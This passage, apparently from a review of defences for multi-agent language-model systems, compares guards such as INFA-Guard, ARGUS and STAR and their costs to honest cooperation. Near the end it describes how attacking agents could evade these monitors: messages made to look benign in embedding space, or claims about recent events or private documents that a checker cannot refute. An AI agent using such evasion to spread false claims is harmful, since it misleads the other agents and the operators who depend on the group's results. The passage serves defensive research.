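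SAIGuard, a defence from June 2026, simulates each message's effect on the group before delivering it, in order to stop harmful messages before any agent reads them. INFA-Guard, by contrast, must wait for a round of conversation. But a message with a large effect is not necessarily false. If most of the group favoured Saturn, a convincing argument for Jupiter would also change many answers. A simulation can distinguish these cases only if it also shows which change would be an improvement.

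### What each defence needs

The defences suit different operators because they depend on different kinds of knowledge.

| Defence | Source of the truth | Extra model use | Evidence before it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFA-Guard | GPT-4o, for misled agents' messages only | 7–9% more tokens | Labelled training conversations and one round |
| ARGUS | The correcting agent's own knowledge | 7.7 times the tokens | None, it checks the first messages |
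| STAR | The checking model's own knowledge | Twice the tokens | None, it checks each round's messages |
| Trust weights | The operator's test questions | Runs on the test questions | A record over several tasks |

If the group works on public facts that a strong model can supply, STAR seems the best of the four methods because it needs no training and costs much less than ARGUS. A checker that relies on its own knowledge would be of little use for a company's private sales figures, but test questions with known answers could still work because the company can write them from its own records.

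Checking may also be unreliable when the checker runs on the same language model as the agents, because a false claim that fools the agents could fool the checker too. Using a different model, or giving the checker a search tool as He and colleagues did for A-Trust, would reduce this risk.

### The cost to honest cooperation

Defensive measures can make honest agents worse at working together, as stubbornness does in the opinion model. Abedini and colleagues add that a stubborn agent pulls the group's average towards its own view even when it is honest but not very competent. They therefore propose combining moderate stubbornness with adjustable trust.

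In tests by Zhou and colleagues, several defences made results worse. On arithmetic questions under attack, 18 per cent of GPT-4o-mini agents ended up wrong or malicious without a defence. This rose to 31 per cent with AgentSafe, which restricts the flow of information and checks agents' identities. With the method of Xie and colleagues, which questions suspicious agents, it was 27 per cent when suspects received guidance and 36 per cent when the group expelled them. In one case, with Qwen3-235B under memory attack, encouraging agents to challenge one another raised the rate from 44 to 54 per cent. INFA-Guard never did worse than no defence in these tests.

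In early tests of ARGUS, monitoring more links generally gave better protection, but Li and colleagues warn that too much intervention might lower task success. Each time a message is rewritten, the change could introduce an error or remove a detail that another agent needed.

The main results for INFA-Guard, ARGUS and STAR all come from groups under attack, so they do not show how a defended group performs when every agent is honest, which is the normal situation for most operators. Becker and colleagues tested this for their one-sentence warning and found no significant loss of accuracy under voting. This test matters even more for a defence that rewrites messages, because it can replace a correct minority view with the checker's own mistake.

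### Which of them face near-benign messages

Zhang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN and the token-confidence defence against near-benign attacks. The INFA-Guard, ARGUS and STAR studies include no such attack, and the SAIGuard study does not repeat Zhang and colleagues' attacks. Abedini and colleagues used attackers that openly defended a wrong answer and rebutted their peers.

INFA-Guard is the most vulnerable to attackers whose messages lie close to benign ones in embedding space, because it uses embeddings to choose which agents to target. Such an attacker could escape the malicious label, and the embedding of an agent that adopted its message might hardly change. The graph could still help if other agents' answers revealed the attacker, but INFA-Guard would first have to detect that those agents had changed.

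ARGUS and STAR should be less sensitive to this disguise, since a false statement is still false when it copies the wording of a true one. The claims in MisinfoTask are meant to look harmless, so it is the closest of these tests to a near-benign attack, but Li and colleagues did not measure how close the attackers' messages were to benign ones in embedding space. An attacker facing a checker would probably use a different disguise, such as a claim about a recent event or a private document that the checker cannot refute.
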